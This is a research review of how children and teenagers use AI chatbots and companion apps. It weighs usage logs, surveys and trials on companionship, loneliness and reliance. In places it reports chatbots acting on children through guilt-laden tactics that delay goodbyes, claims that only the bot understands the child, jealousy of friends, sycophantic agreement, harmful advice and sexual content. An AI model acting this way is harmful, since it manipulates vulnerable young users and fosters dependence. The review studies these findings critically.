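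These numbers are alarming for ten-year-olds, but they are shares of days among chatbot users, and most children that age in the usage study didn't use chatbots. They also come from only 429 children under 12, who contributed 4,362 user-app-days. The busiest user in the study had 364, so one equally active child could account for 8 percent of the under-12 total. The sample may also be skewed, because parents may be more inclined to monitor a young child who already takes risks, while older teenagers are better at avoiding the monitored device. I still expect some real age difference, since older pupils have more homework to give to a chatbot, but its size is uncertain.

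#### Words

Children typed the most words on days when their chats involved violence, followed by sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support. Maheux and colleagues treat word count as a proxy for engagement. This is the closest either study comes to linking long chats with their content, and it suggests that they involve fantasy and company more than homework.

The link between violent themes and word counts is weaker evidence that violence keeps children chatting than it appears. Role-play consists of writing, while a homework question can be very short, so an hour of each would produce different word counts. And because one instance is enough for a label, long days would collect more labels even if violence didn't keep children chatting. A fairer test would compare the share of messages with each theme in long and short sessions.

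### Which way the errors run

Maheux and colleagues believe their usage figures are too low, and they are probably right about time spent. Aura's records leave out chatbots in a web browser, voice conversations, chatbots inside other apps, and anything on a school laptop or a friend's phone. Pupils may well do much of their homework in a browser, so leaving out browser chats could distort the measured split between homework and companionship as well as the total. A blank day in the keyboard record can mean that the child didn't chat or had turned the keyboard off, and children seem most likely to turn it off before an explicit conversation.

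It is harder to tell which way the sample is biased. Parents who pay for monitoring may supervise more closely than most, which would reduce use. But some will have bought the app because they were already worried about their child's online activity, which would suggest higher use. The researchers knew almost nothing about the families apart from age, so they couldn't adjust for income or other differences. Some of the ages are also unreliable. The content study includes eight users listed as one year old, presumably because a parent mistyped a birth year or lent someone the device.

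Two other gaps matter more for judging harm. The keystroke records don't include the chatbot's replies, so they can't show whether the child or the character steered a story towards violence. Neither study measured mood, sleep, friendships or grades, so it's unclear whether a child who typed for three hours a day was thriving or miserable.

Five of the usage study's eight authors and six of the content study's nine also worked for Aura, a company that benefits when parents worry about what their children do online. The papers disclose this, and the usage study's main finding, that most children barely use these apps, does little to promote the company.

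### Newer figures

All of the Aura data are more than a year old and end before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s and before OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Adoption has also grown quickly since then. Qustodio's *Annual Report 2025*, from another maker of parental-control software, found that almost one in three children used the ChatGPT app in 2025, up from one in 11 the year before. The ChatGPT website rose from 18th to fifth among the sites children visited most, which suggests that Aura's records miss substantial browser use. PKDP's *Internet of Children 2026* (2026) found that 43 percent of 7- to 14-year-olds in Poland used ChatGPT, in the app or online. In the Aura usage data, about 28 percent of 8- to 14-year-olds had used any chatbot app. The countries and methods differ too much to attribute that gap to growth, and neither newer report's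 figures cover how long children chat.

OpenAI's first report on teenage use put the average at under 15 minutes a day and found that less than 2 percent of teenagers chat for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story from October. These figures come from OpenAI's own records, so they should cover whole sessions and not just typing. That alone could explain much of the difference from Aura's 2.37 minutes.

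The 2 percent figure is more interesting because it concerns continuous sessions, but it comes without a time period. If it means 2 percent of teenagers on any given day, and each day's 2 percent were a new random sample, about 45 percent of teenagers would have at least one three-hour session within a month. The same teenagers would probably recur, so the actual share would be lower. If it means 2 percent over several weeks, such sessions are rare. Either way, the figure represents up to 20,000 of every million teenage users. The figures also don't cover companion apps or show what the long sessions were for.

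The statistics also depend on OpenAI knowing which users are teenagers. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* explains that the teen version applies automatically to accounts identified as under 18. A 15-year-old misidentified as an adult may be left out of both the statistics and the protections.

OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of those chats would have ended within five minutes anyway, perhaps because it was bedtime or the homework was done. The company could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random sample of long conversations and measuring how much longer they last.

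## What children and parents report in surveys

Surveys can cover many of the chats that device logs miss and show how children felt about them. But the results depend on how researchers word their questions, especially questions about companionship.

Several of these surveys also reach children through their parents. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS invited children to an online questionnaire through parents on its opinion panel, and Herbert and colleagues recruited in a similar way. The child answers the questions but knows that a parent agreed to the survey and may be nearby.

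### How many children use chatbots

Most children in Britain, Australia and the United States have now tried a chatbot. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about eight in ten children in Britain have done so, compared with two thirds of adults. Herbert and colleagues found that 78 percent of Australians aged 10 to 17 had used an assistant, and 65 percent had used one in the previous four weeks. HispanicAd's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) summarises a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, in which 64 percent used chatbots and about three in ten used them every day.

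Common Sense Media ran two surveys of American 9- to 17-year-olds in spring 2026. In the first, reported in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026), 67 percent had used a chatbot. The second covered all kinds of screen media. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) breaks down the second survey's results by year of age. It reports that 36 percent of 9-year-olds, 55 percent of 11-year-olds and 73 percent of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Children also tend to get their own phones around these ages, and more than half have one by 11 (Common Sense Media, 2026).

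Among children aged 9 to 12, 58 percent had used a chatbot in the first survey and 49 percent in the second. The second survey was about free time, so a ten-year-old who had only used a chatbot in class might have answered yes to the first and no to the second. That would fit the first survey's finding that 47 percent of AI users aged 9 to 12 used it on a school device.

Most of the published figures show how often children chat, and few show for how long. Of the Australian children who had used a chatbot, 20 percent did so at least daily. The second American survey is an exception, with children who had used AI the day before typically reporting about an hour of use. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026) adds that only 18 percent of the 9- to 12-year-olds who had ever tried a chatbot had used one that day. Averaged across all users of that age, this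 is roughly 11 minutes a day if the mean is close to the median, which is still several times the typing time in Aura's logs. The hour figure also doesn't show whether children chatted in one sitting or several.

Two more surveys include questions about companionship. The Jed Foundation, a US suicide prevention charity, surveyed middle and high school students at 21 schools enrolled in its programmes, so its results don't represent the whole country. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey that Gallup ran with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Many of the respondents were adults.

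| Survey | Who answered | When | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | April and May 2025 | 72% had used an AI companion |
| Pew, in HispanicAd | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Published December 2025 | 64% used chatbots |
| Jed Foundation, in EconoTimes | 5,560 US middle and high school students | October 2025 to April 2026 | 12% used AI for friendship or companionship |
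| Herbert and colleagues | 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 | February and March 2026 | 78% had used an assistant, 8% a companion |
| Common Sense Media, on AI | 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 | March 2026 | 67% had used a chatbot |
| Common Sense Media, on all media | 1,211 US children aged 9 to 17 | April and May 2026 | 65% had used AI in their free time |
| Gallup, in Gault | About 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Published November 2026 | 33% had used AI as a companion |

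### Why companion use is 72 percent in one survey and 8 percent in another

Researchers can define companion use by what the child does with the chatbot, which product the child uses, or why the child uses it.

| Definition | What children answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By behaviour | How often they interact with "AI companions", described as digital friends or characters for personal conversation, including ChatGPT when used that way (*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*) | 72% of US teenagers had done so at least once |
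| By product | Which apps on a list they had ever used, with the researchers then counting those marketed as companions (Herbert and colleagues) | 8% of Australian children |
| By motive | Why they had ever used an assistant or companion, with "I wanted a friend" as one possible answer (Herbert and colleagues) | 5% of users, or about 4% of all the children |

The behavioural definition is very broad, since one idle conversation with ChatGPT was enough to count. The product definition includes a child who opened Character.AI once out of curiosity but leaves out one who confides in ChatGPT every night.

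The same spread appears within the Australian survey. About 43 percent of all the children had used a chatbot for a personal or social purpose, a category that includes asking about physical health. About 23 percent gave a personal or social motive, and about 13 percent had used one to hang out or chat about their interests. (These percentages of all children are converted from the published percentages of users.) Depending on the question used, one could accurately say that either 4 percent or 43 percent of Australian children turn to AI for personal reasons.

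The American figure also shrinks when the question is more specific. Robb and Mann asked teenagers how they used or viewed AI companions, and 33 percent of the whole sample chose some kind of social interaction or relationship. Only 9 percent chose "a friend or best friend", and 8 percent chose romance or flirting. The most common answer, at 46 percent, was "a tool or program". Some of these teenagers may have been thinking of ordinary homework use despite the instructions, and others may have talked to a character but still regarded it as software.

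The 9 percent of Americans who saw a companion as a friend and the 8 percent of Australians who had used a companion app are measures of different things. In the Australian survey, 45 percent of companion users had used one for any of the personal or social purposes listed, slightly below the figure for assistants. Herbert and colleagues suggest that some children may have been reluctant to admit such uses, or that the list missed some.

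Gallup's 33 percent is harder to interpret because respondents decided for themselves what using AI "as a companion" meant, and their definitions may have varied by country. According to Gault, almost half of Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland. Some surveys don't separate companions from other chatbots. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) puts ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI in a single category.

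The product figure is the relevant one for a law that covers companion apps. It would be a poor guide to emotional reliance, because teenagers do much of their confiding in assistants. The 72 percent figure is an even worse guide, since it mostly shows how many teenagers have tried a personal chat.

### Asking for advice and telling secrets

Children more commonly consult chatbots for advice than for friendship. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 57 percent of the children who used AI had asked it about their health or body, 49 percent had asked about decisions on their future, and 37 percent had discussed feelings or personal problems. That last share rose with age, from 29 percent among 9- to 12-year-olds to 48 percent among 16- and 17-year-olds. Among Australian users, 22 percent had chatted about feelings or challenges and 20 percent had asked for advice about mental health.

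The figure from the Jed Foundation's survey is much higher, with 57 percent of students saying they had turned to AI when they were sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. But this may include a good deal of homework help, because a student who felt overwhelmed by an essay and asked ChatGPT for an outline may have answered yes.

Most children still prefer to talk to people about feelings or personal problems. Asked whom they would go to first, 56 percent of American children chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot. Less happy children were more likely to choose a chatbot, with 16 percent of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10 doing so, compared with 2 percent of those who rated it 9 or 10. For schoolwork, 58 percent of children would go to an adult first and 23 percent to a chatbot.

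Children often start to confide in an assistant only after using it for other things. Of the Australian children who had talked to ChatGPT about something personal, 9 percent did so the first time they used it, 34 percent after using it a few times and 35 percent after using it many times. A child whose parent sets up an account for algebra may therefore begin using it for personal conversations within a few months. However, these figures rely on the children's memories and exclude those who stopped using ChatGPT before they discussed anything personal.

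Of the Australian users, 12 percent had told a chatbot things they hadn't told anyone else. In the 2025 American survey, 33 percent of companion users had chosen a companion over a person for an important or serious conversation, though about half of them had done so only once or twice. Confiding in a chatbot isn't necessarily a bad sign, since teenagers also keep diaries, and a child may try out a difficult subject on a chatbot before raising it with a parent. The risk is greatest when the matter is dangerous and no person ever hears of it. Among American children who had discussed feelings or problems with AI, 39 percent said that a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support, though many of the others may not have needed it.

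### What parents know

Herbert and colleagues asked parents which chatbots their child had used and compared their answers with the child's. Of the parents whose child had used an assistant, 85 percent knew about it, compared with 43 percent of those whose child had used a companion chatbot.

Some of this gap comes from how common assistants are. A mother who has no idea what her son does online will usually be right if she ticks ChatGPT, because most teenagers use it. A parent is much less likely to guess Character.AI or Chai, which only a few percent of children have used. So the 85 percent figure probably overstates how much parents know about their children's use of assistants.

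The 43 percent figure is also uncertain. About 160 children in the survey had used a companion chatbot, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The panel was not a random sample, which adds to the uncertainty. The figure may also be too high, because children who hide a companion from their parents may have hidden it from the survey too.

Parents' own experience may explain part of the gap. Most parents (87 percent) had used an assistant, but only 5 percent had used a companion. Among parents whose child used an assistant, 87 percent of those who had used one themselves knew about the child's use, compared with 55 percent of those who hadn't. Trying a chatbot may help parents recognise what a child is doing, or parents who like technology may have set up the accounts. Berkane and colleagues' forum posts also suggested that parents can know that a child chats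 without knowing why.

Children often don't tell adults when something goes wrong. In the March survey, 17 percent of American chatbot users said that a chatbot had shown or said something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. The last time it happened, 33 percent of them told a trusted adult, 53 percent didn't, and the rest declined to say. Of the Australian children whom a chatbot had made feel bad, 63 percent had told someone at least some of the time. This share may be higher because the question covered every such occasion and telling anyone, including a friend. It was 59 percent among teenagers and 73 percent among 10- to 12-year-olds.

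Among surveyed American children who used AI every day, 34 percent said no parent had talked to them about using it safely.

### Children who use companions more

In the Australian survey, 17 percent of the 150 children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion chatbot, compared with 7 percent of children without any disability. Among the 96 teenagers who identified as gay, lesbian, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse, 27 percent had used one, compared with 8 percent of straight teenagers.

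Each of these percentages represents about 26 young people. Allowing for sampling error alone, the first figure could be anywhere from about 11 to 23 percent and the second from about 18 to 36 percent. The differences are large enough to take seriously, but the exact ratios are unreliable. Another 153 teenagers, more than the number who identified as sexually diverse, declined to answer the question about sexuality. Their answers could have changed the result.

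The groups also used chatbots differently. Among users with a mental health condition (126 children), 39 percent had asked for advice about mental health and 35 percent had chatted about feelings or challenges. Sexually diverse users (86 teenagers) were more likely than straight users to have used a chatbot to flirt, date or be romantic (21 percent compared with 5 percent) and to have told one a secret (29 percent compared with 10 percent). Herbert and colleagues suggest that these teenagers may be looking for connection that they can't easily find offline. Sexually diverse users were also more likely to have experienced a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction (31 percent compared with 16 percent).

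Children with a diagnosed mental health condition used companions at high rates, but they were a small group. Of the roughly 160 children who had used a companion, about five in six had no such diagnosis. Some of them may have had an undiagnosed condition, but safeguards that apply only to children with a known diagnosis would miss most companion users.

### Good experiences and bad ones

Herbert and colleagues asked users how often a chatbot had made them feel each of 13 emotions. Of these users, 85 percent said they had felt something positive at least some of the time, and 47 percent said the same of something negative.

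| Positive feeling | Share of users | Negative feeling | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed or knowledgeable | 75% | Confused | 36% |
| Reassured or proved right | 62% | Annoyed, frustrated or angry | 26% |
| Smart or clever | 59% | Worried or anxious | 20% |
| Happy or excited | 58% | Embarrassed or ashamed | 15% |
| Liked, valued or accepted | 45% | Hopeless | 15% |
| Attractive | 25% | Sad, upset or hurt | 14% |
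| | | Unsafe or uncomfortable | 14% |

Children's feelings about a chatbot don't always show whether it helped or harmed them. A child may feel "proved right" because a sycophantic chatbot agreed with her about a quarrel in which she was wrong. Another may feel confused by a good explanation of fractions. Reports of feeling "hopeless" or "unsafe" are more worrying, but children were counted even if they had felt this way only once in several years of use, and the figures don't show what had happened.

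One in five users reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The most common kind was controlling behaviour, which 13 percent reported. This included a chatbot trying to keep the child talking (8 percent), suggesting that only it understood the child (5 percent), and saying it was jealous of time the child spent with friends or family (3 percent). Six percent had received advice that could hurt them or someone else, and 6 percent had experienced bullying or hateful remarks. Among teenagers, 7 percent had received nude or sexual images or had a sexual chat, but the researchers don't know how many had asked for this content.

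Companion apps can't account for all the reported problems. Only about a tenth of users in the survey used them, while a fifth of users reported a problem. Even if every companion user had reported one, about half of the children with a problem would have used only assistants. Some of these incidents may have been mild. For example, a ten-year-old could think an assistant is trying to keep her talking because it ends every answer by offering to do more.

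Many children wouldn't know how to report an incident to the company. Fifty-two percent of users were unsure whether their chatbots had a reporting option, and 16 percent said that none did.

Surveys give less detail on the benefits of companionship, partly because researchers have asked about them less. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, 39 percent of companion users said they had applied a social skill practised with a companion in real life, most often starting a conversation. This gives some support to the idea that teenagers can rehearse social skills with a companion, but they were judging their own progress and nobody observed the conversations. In the same group, 34 percent had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, most of them only once or twice.

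Few teenagers in the survey seemed to prefer companions to people. Eighty percent of users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6 percent spent less. Sixty-seven percent of teenagers found conversations with companions less satisfying than those with friends, while 10 percent found them more satisfying. The second comparison is weaker evidence because it includes teenagers who had never used a companion.

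Creative use is far more common than friendship, though it gets less attention. Three quarters of the American children who used AI had made something with it, such as images, stories or music. One child listed "making creatures (my personal fave)" among the uses that adults overlook. Among Australian users, 12 percent had role-played with a chatbot. Role-play can be creative writing, company or both, so a child who spends an evening inventing a story with a character might reasonably choose any of several survey answers.

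#### Signs of reliance

In the March survey, 29 percent of AI users gave at least one of three answers that Common Sense Media counts as a sign of dependency, though the answers measure different things. Twenty percent said they would find it hard to go without AI for a month, but the survey's definition of AI included search summaries and writing aids such as Grammarly, so some may have been thinking only of the inconvenience. Sixteen percent of those who used AI for schoolwork said they found it difficult to start or complete homework without it, which is a concern about learning but doesn't measure attachment.

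The third answer comes closest to emotional reliance. Eleven percent agreed that AI sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people did. The share was 22 percent among children who found it hard to make friends and 8 percent among those who didn't. A child can feel understood by AI and still be able to stop using it. The Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected describe stronger attachments, including grief, which a national survey with three short questions could easily miss.

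### Why the link with loneliness has no direction

Several of the surveys found that children who use AI more, or use it for company, are lonelier. In Gallup's study, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. In the March survey, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never.

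Gallup measured loneliness and AI use in the same questionnaire, so its results can't distinguish between the displacement and compensation hypotheses. Gault quotes the researchers' warning that other circumstances might help explain the link between loneliness and AI use.

Such circumstances can produce a large difference even when chatbots have no effect. Gallup found that young people with no trusted adult outside the family were more likely to lack friendships of every kind it studied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 teenagers have no such adult, and that 60 percent of them are lonely and 60 percent use AI as a friend. Among the other 700, both figures are 20 percent. Suppose also that within each group, users and non-users are equally likely to be lonely. There would then be 320 users, of whom 136 (about 43 percent) are lonely, and 680 non-users, of whom 184 (27 percent)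 are lonely. A survey would find a gap of more than 15 points, and removing the chatbots would not narrow it.

Another reason for caution is that the March survey's loneliness figures cover AI of every kind, including the summaries in Google search results, which seem unlikely to cause loneliness. Age may contribute to any link between AI use and loneliness, since older teenagers use AI more and may also be lonelier.

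The Jed Foundation's results are more serious but have the same limitation. Students who asked AI for advice on relationships or problems had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, and those who used it for friendship were more likely to report a past suicide attempt, which may well have happened before they started using the chatbot. The result is still useful to schools and companies because it means students who use AI for friendship are more likely than others to need help, whatever the cause.

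Common Sense Media plans further surveys in its AI series, but each will recruit a new group of children, so the series can show whether loneliness and AI use rise together across the country, but not whether a particular child was lonely before she started using chatbots.

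## Experiments and follow-up studies on companionship and emotional reliance

A randomised trial can test whether chatbots make children lonelier, because researchers decide by lot who chats, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. Surveys can't distinguish this effect from lonely children seeking out chatbots. No published trial appears to have measured how weeks of companion chat affect loneliness, friendships or emotional reliance in under-18s. The trials that assigned people to chat for weeks all involved adults. The closest evidence on minors comes from an experiment on how a chatbot talks and a follow-up study from China.

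### Friendly and plain chatbots

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed two short chatbot conversations to 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and to one parent of each. In both conversations, classmates have ignored a student's ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to tell them how it felt. The "relational" chatbot talks like a friend, saying it cares and is always there to listen. The "transparent" one gives similar advice but mentions that AI doesn't have feelings, and refers to what students in general go through. The conversations were almost the same length, and the researchers randomised their order.

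Children then chose the chatbot they would prefer for themselves, and parents chose for their child.

| Preferred chatbot | Children | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out 31 children who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. With those children included, about 60 percent preferred the relational one.

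Children also rated the relational chatbot as more human-like, likeable and trustworthy. The largest gap was in emotional closeness, at 3.62 out of 5 compared with 2.83. Kim and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the children found both chatbots similarly helpful. If that conclusion is right, a company could remove the caring language without children finding the chatbot much less helpful. But the relational chatbot led by 0.41 points in helpfulness, more than its 0.31-point lead in trust, although only the trust gap was statistically significant.

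The children who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have more difficulties. On scales where the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, they scored 46.6 for family relationships, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent chatbot. They scored 51.3 for anxiety, compared with 44.9, and 55.8 for stress, compared with 51.6. Their friendships scored about four points worse than those of children who liked both chatbots equally. Depression did not clearly differ, and the difference in social isolation was small enough to be due to chance. Only about 35 children preferred the transparent chatbot, so the true gaps could be much smaller or larger.

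This experiment measured preference rather than harm. The children only read conversations, and liking a warm reply doesn't mean they would come to rely on it. The student in the story also thanks the relational chatbot but not the other, which may have influenced the children. And 58 percent of them had used a companion app, compared with 8 percent in the Australian survey by Herbert and colleagues, so they were not typical. Still, if anxious children and those with difficult family relationships are most drawn to this style, a company that adopts it will probably appeal most to the children clinicians worry about.

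### Following children over time

Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* and called long-term evidence on depression and anxiety in adolescents "especially limited". One long-term study they describe, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 5,057 Chinese pupils in spring 2022 and 3,843 of them again that autumn. The average age was 13. The pupils who dropped out, about a quarter, differed slightly from the rest in anxiety, depression and dependence on AI.

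If depression leads children to use AI, heavy users will be more depressed than other children even if AI has no effect on them. To address this possible reverse causation, Huang and colleagues used a cross-lagged model, which has the same form as the earlier equations for loneliness and chat. They tested whether depression in spring predicted dependence in autumn among children who were equally dependent in spring, and whether dependence in spring predicted depression in autumn among children who were equally depressed in spring.

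| Spring measure | Autumn measure | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 (could be chance) |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 (could be chance) |

The first row means that a child who was one standard deviation more depressed in spring scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on dependence in autumn. Huang and colleagues take the results as a sign that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now.

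However, a cross-lagged model can find effects that don't exist. Suppose that every child has a usual level of loneliness and a usual level of chatting, that shyness raises both, and that neither affects the other. Loneliness scores vary from day to day, so a single score is an imperfect measure of a child's usual level. How much she chats provides more information about that level, and so helps predict her next loneliness score. If half the variation in both loneliness and chatting scores is stable, and the stable parts have a correlation of 0.6, the model will give chatting a coefficient of about 0.16, which is larger than any in the table.

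With three or more rounds of questionnaires, researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each child with her own average. Huang and colleagues had only two rounds, so they could only compare children with one another. The link from depression to later dependence may therefore be partly due to this bias. The near-zero link from dependence to later depression is harder to dismiss, since the same bias would normally have raised it too.

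But the study may have little to do with today's chatbots. Its definition of AI included service robots and voice assistants such as Siri. The paper also lists ChatGPT among the examples given to pupils, but ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so either the dates or the account of the questionnaire must be wrong. The share of "dependent" pupils rose from 17 to 24 percent, but a pupil counted as dependent even if they agreed with only one of the five statements about dependence and disagreed with the other four.

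The pupils' motives are more relevant to the difference between companionship and homework. Those who used AI to escape problems or avoid being alone scored higher on dependence six months later, with coefficients of 0.11 to 0.12. Using it for information or entertainment didn't predict later dependence. Nagata and colleagues describe a similar pattern among young adults. Emotional use was associated with more depression and anxiety, and use for learning with less.

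At least one trial with adolescents is planned. In *Guiding Adolescents' Appropriate Use of AI for Emotional Support*, Chen, Hu and Liu (2026) plan to teach 300 students how to use AI for emotional support and compare their feelings and grades with those of 200 others. They registered the trial in April 2026, while it was still in development, and plan to finish it in December 2027. It will test the teaching more than the chatbots. According to the registration, the students are in four classes. If whole classes receive the lessons together, one unusually happy or unhappy class could distort the result.

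### Adults assigned to chat

De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot relieved adults' loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the experiments involved adults recruited online, and people who started out lonelier felt less lonely afterwards. This relief helps someone having a bad evening, but it may not build up over weeks.

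The University of British Columbia press release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year students. Each day they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot seemed to ease negative mood, and the university notes that the trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

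*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games every day for three weeks. It found no significant effect on their social lives or relationships. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against claims that companions are addictive by nature, but it may not apply to people who seek out a companion, as most users presumably do.

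The largest trial, reported by Fréget, Reshef and Senik in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Those asked to chat became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the group asked to chat also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

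| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Length | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 students | Texting a peer, or a journal | 2 weeks | No better than a journal for loneliness |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 people | Word games | 3 weeks | No significant social effect |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | Usual life | 4 weeks | More loneliness and less contact |

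These results may not conflict, because the French trial was far larger than the Replika trial. A trial that splits *N* people into two equal groups has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 ÷ √*N* standard deviations, which is about 0.41 for the Replika trial and 0.05 for the French trial. The Replika trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Because the French trial could detect an effect too small for most people to notice, the size of the increase in loneliness matters more than its existence.

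The drop in time with friends and family is the best support so far for the displacement hypothesis. The researchers decided who would use the chatbot, so the drop can't be explained by solitary people choosing to use it. They also decided before the trial began that they would measure real-life contact, according to *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), so they didn't pick this measure after seeing the results.

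The reason contact fell is less clear. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, leaving a person less inclined to go out. But the control group had no daily task, and writing about their personal lives in a diary every day might also make people brood. A third group that kept diaries would have helped test this.

### Assigned use and chosen use

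In March 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a four-week trial with 981 adults. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) also describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it.

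The trial's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and an event such as a breakup could increase both chatting and loneliness. For this finding, the trial therefore provides no stronger evidence than an ordinary survey with good records.

The comparison of voice and text is more reliable, because the researchers assigned each participant to one or the other. People with voice chatbots at first seemed less lonely than those with text chatbots, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, however, and those who talk to one for an hour may differ from those who type for an hour, so the result doesn't show that a longer voice session cancels the benefit.

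Other studies in which people chose how to use a chatbot have the same difficulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes research in which Character.AI users who disclosed a lot about themselves had worse well-being. The researchers found this striking because confiding in people usually improves well-being. But people in serious trouble have more to disclose, so the disclosure may not have caused their worse well-being.

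Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year, and their results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated. With a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use predicted no significant change, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

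In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study of Chinese students, those who felt supported by a chatbot were later less lonely, but they also became more anxious about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. Students with more support from people got more of the benefit and less of the anxiety. If this holds for younger teenagers, chatbots would help those with the least support from people the least.

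The follow-up studies more consistently support the idea that unhappy people turn to chatbots than the idea that chatbots make them unhappy. The French trial is the main reason to take the second idea seriously as well. Both could be true, but nobody has estimated the two effects well enough to say whether they would produce a downward spiral.

### Chatbots that delay a goodbye

The design of companion apps can also lengthen sessions. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had an OpenAI model pose as a user, who opened with a question or casual remark, chatted for a while and then said goodbye. The researchers identified six tactics in the apps' replies to the goodbye, including implying that the character will be hurt if the user leaves and pressing the user with questions that seem to demand an answer.

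*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a study in which five of six apps used tactics to keep users from leaving. Some replies appealed to guilt or hinted at something the user would miss, and some described the character physically holding the user back. The researchers also tested the tactics on adults from the general population, who stayed longer as a result.

This is good evidence that the wording of a reply can prolong a session, which the correlations with heavy use can't show. It doesn't show that the extra minutes did any harm, and an annoyed user may have stayed only to object. The simulated users were also new to the app, which might respond differently to someone who has talked to the same character every night for months.

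These experiments included no children. Children might be more susceptible than adults, because a polite 12-year-old may feel she has to answer a character who sounds hurt, or less susceptible, because she may be used to game characters who beg her to stay. A company could test this, without exposing any child to a new risk, by removing the tactics from a random half of teenagers' accounts and seeing whether those teenagers log off sooner.

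### Whether adult results apply to children

If the developmental arguments are right, teenagers would react more strongly than adults to a chatbot's approval and find it harder to stop. But children's daily routines partly protect them, because they spend the school day with classmates and often have dinner with their families whether they feel like it or not. An hour with a chatbot can therefore displace less human contact for a child than for an adult who lives alone. The French result on meals may not apply to 13-year-olds at all, except in families where everyone eats separately.

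The type of use also differs, since the French participants had personal conversations with AI tools, while much of the heavy use in the Aura keystroke records was role-play with fictional characters. A teenager who writes a vampire story with a chatbot might enjoy it as a hobby, or might come to prefer the vampire character to her friends. Trials of adults discussing their day can't show which of these happens.

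The UBC students were the closest to teenagers in age. They had also just started university, when many people are lonely but have plenty of new people to meet. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, told UBC that companion chatbots might be valuable for people who are more isolated. That could include a 15-year-old in a small town with no friends at school.

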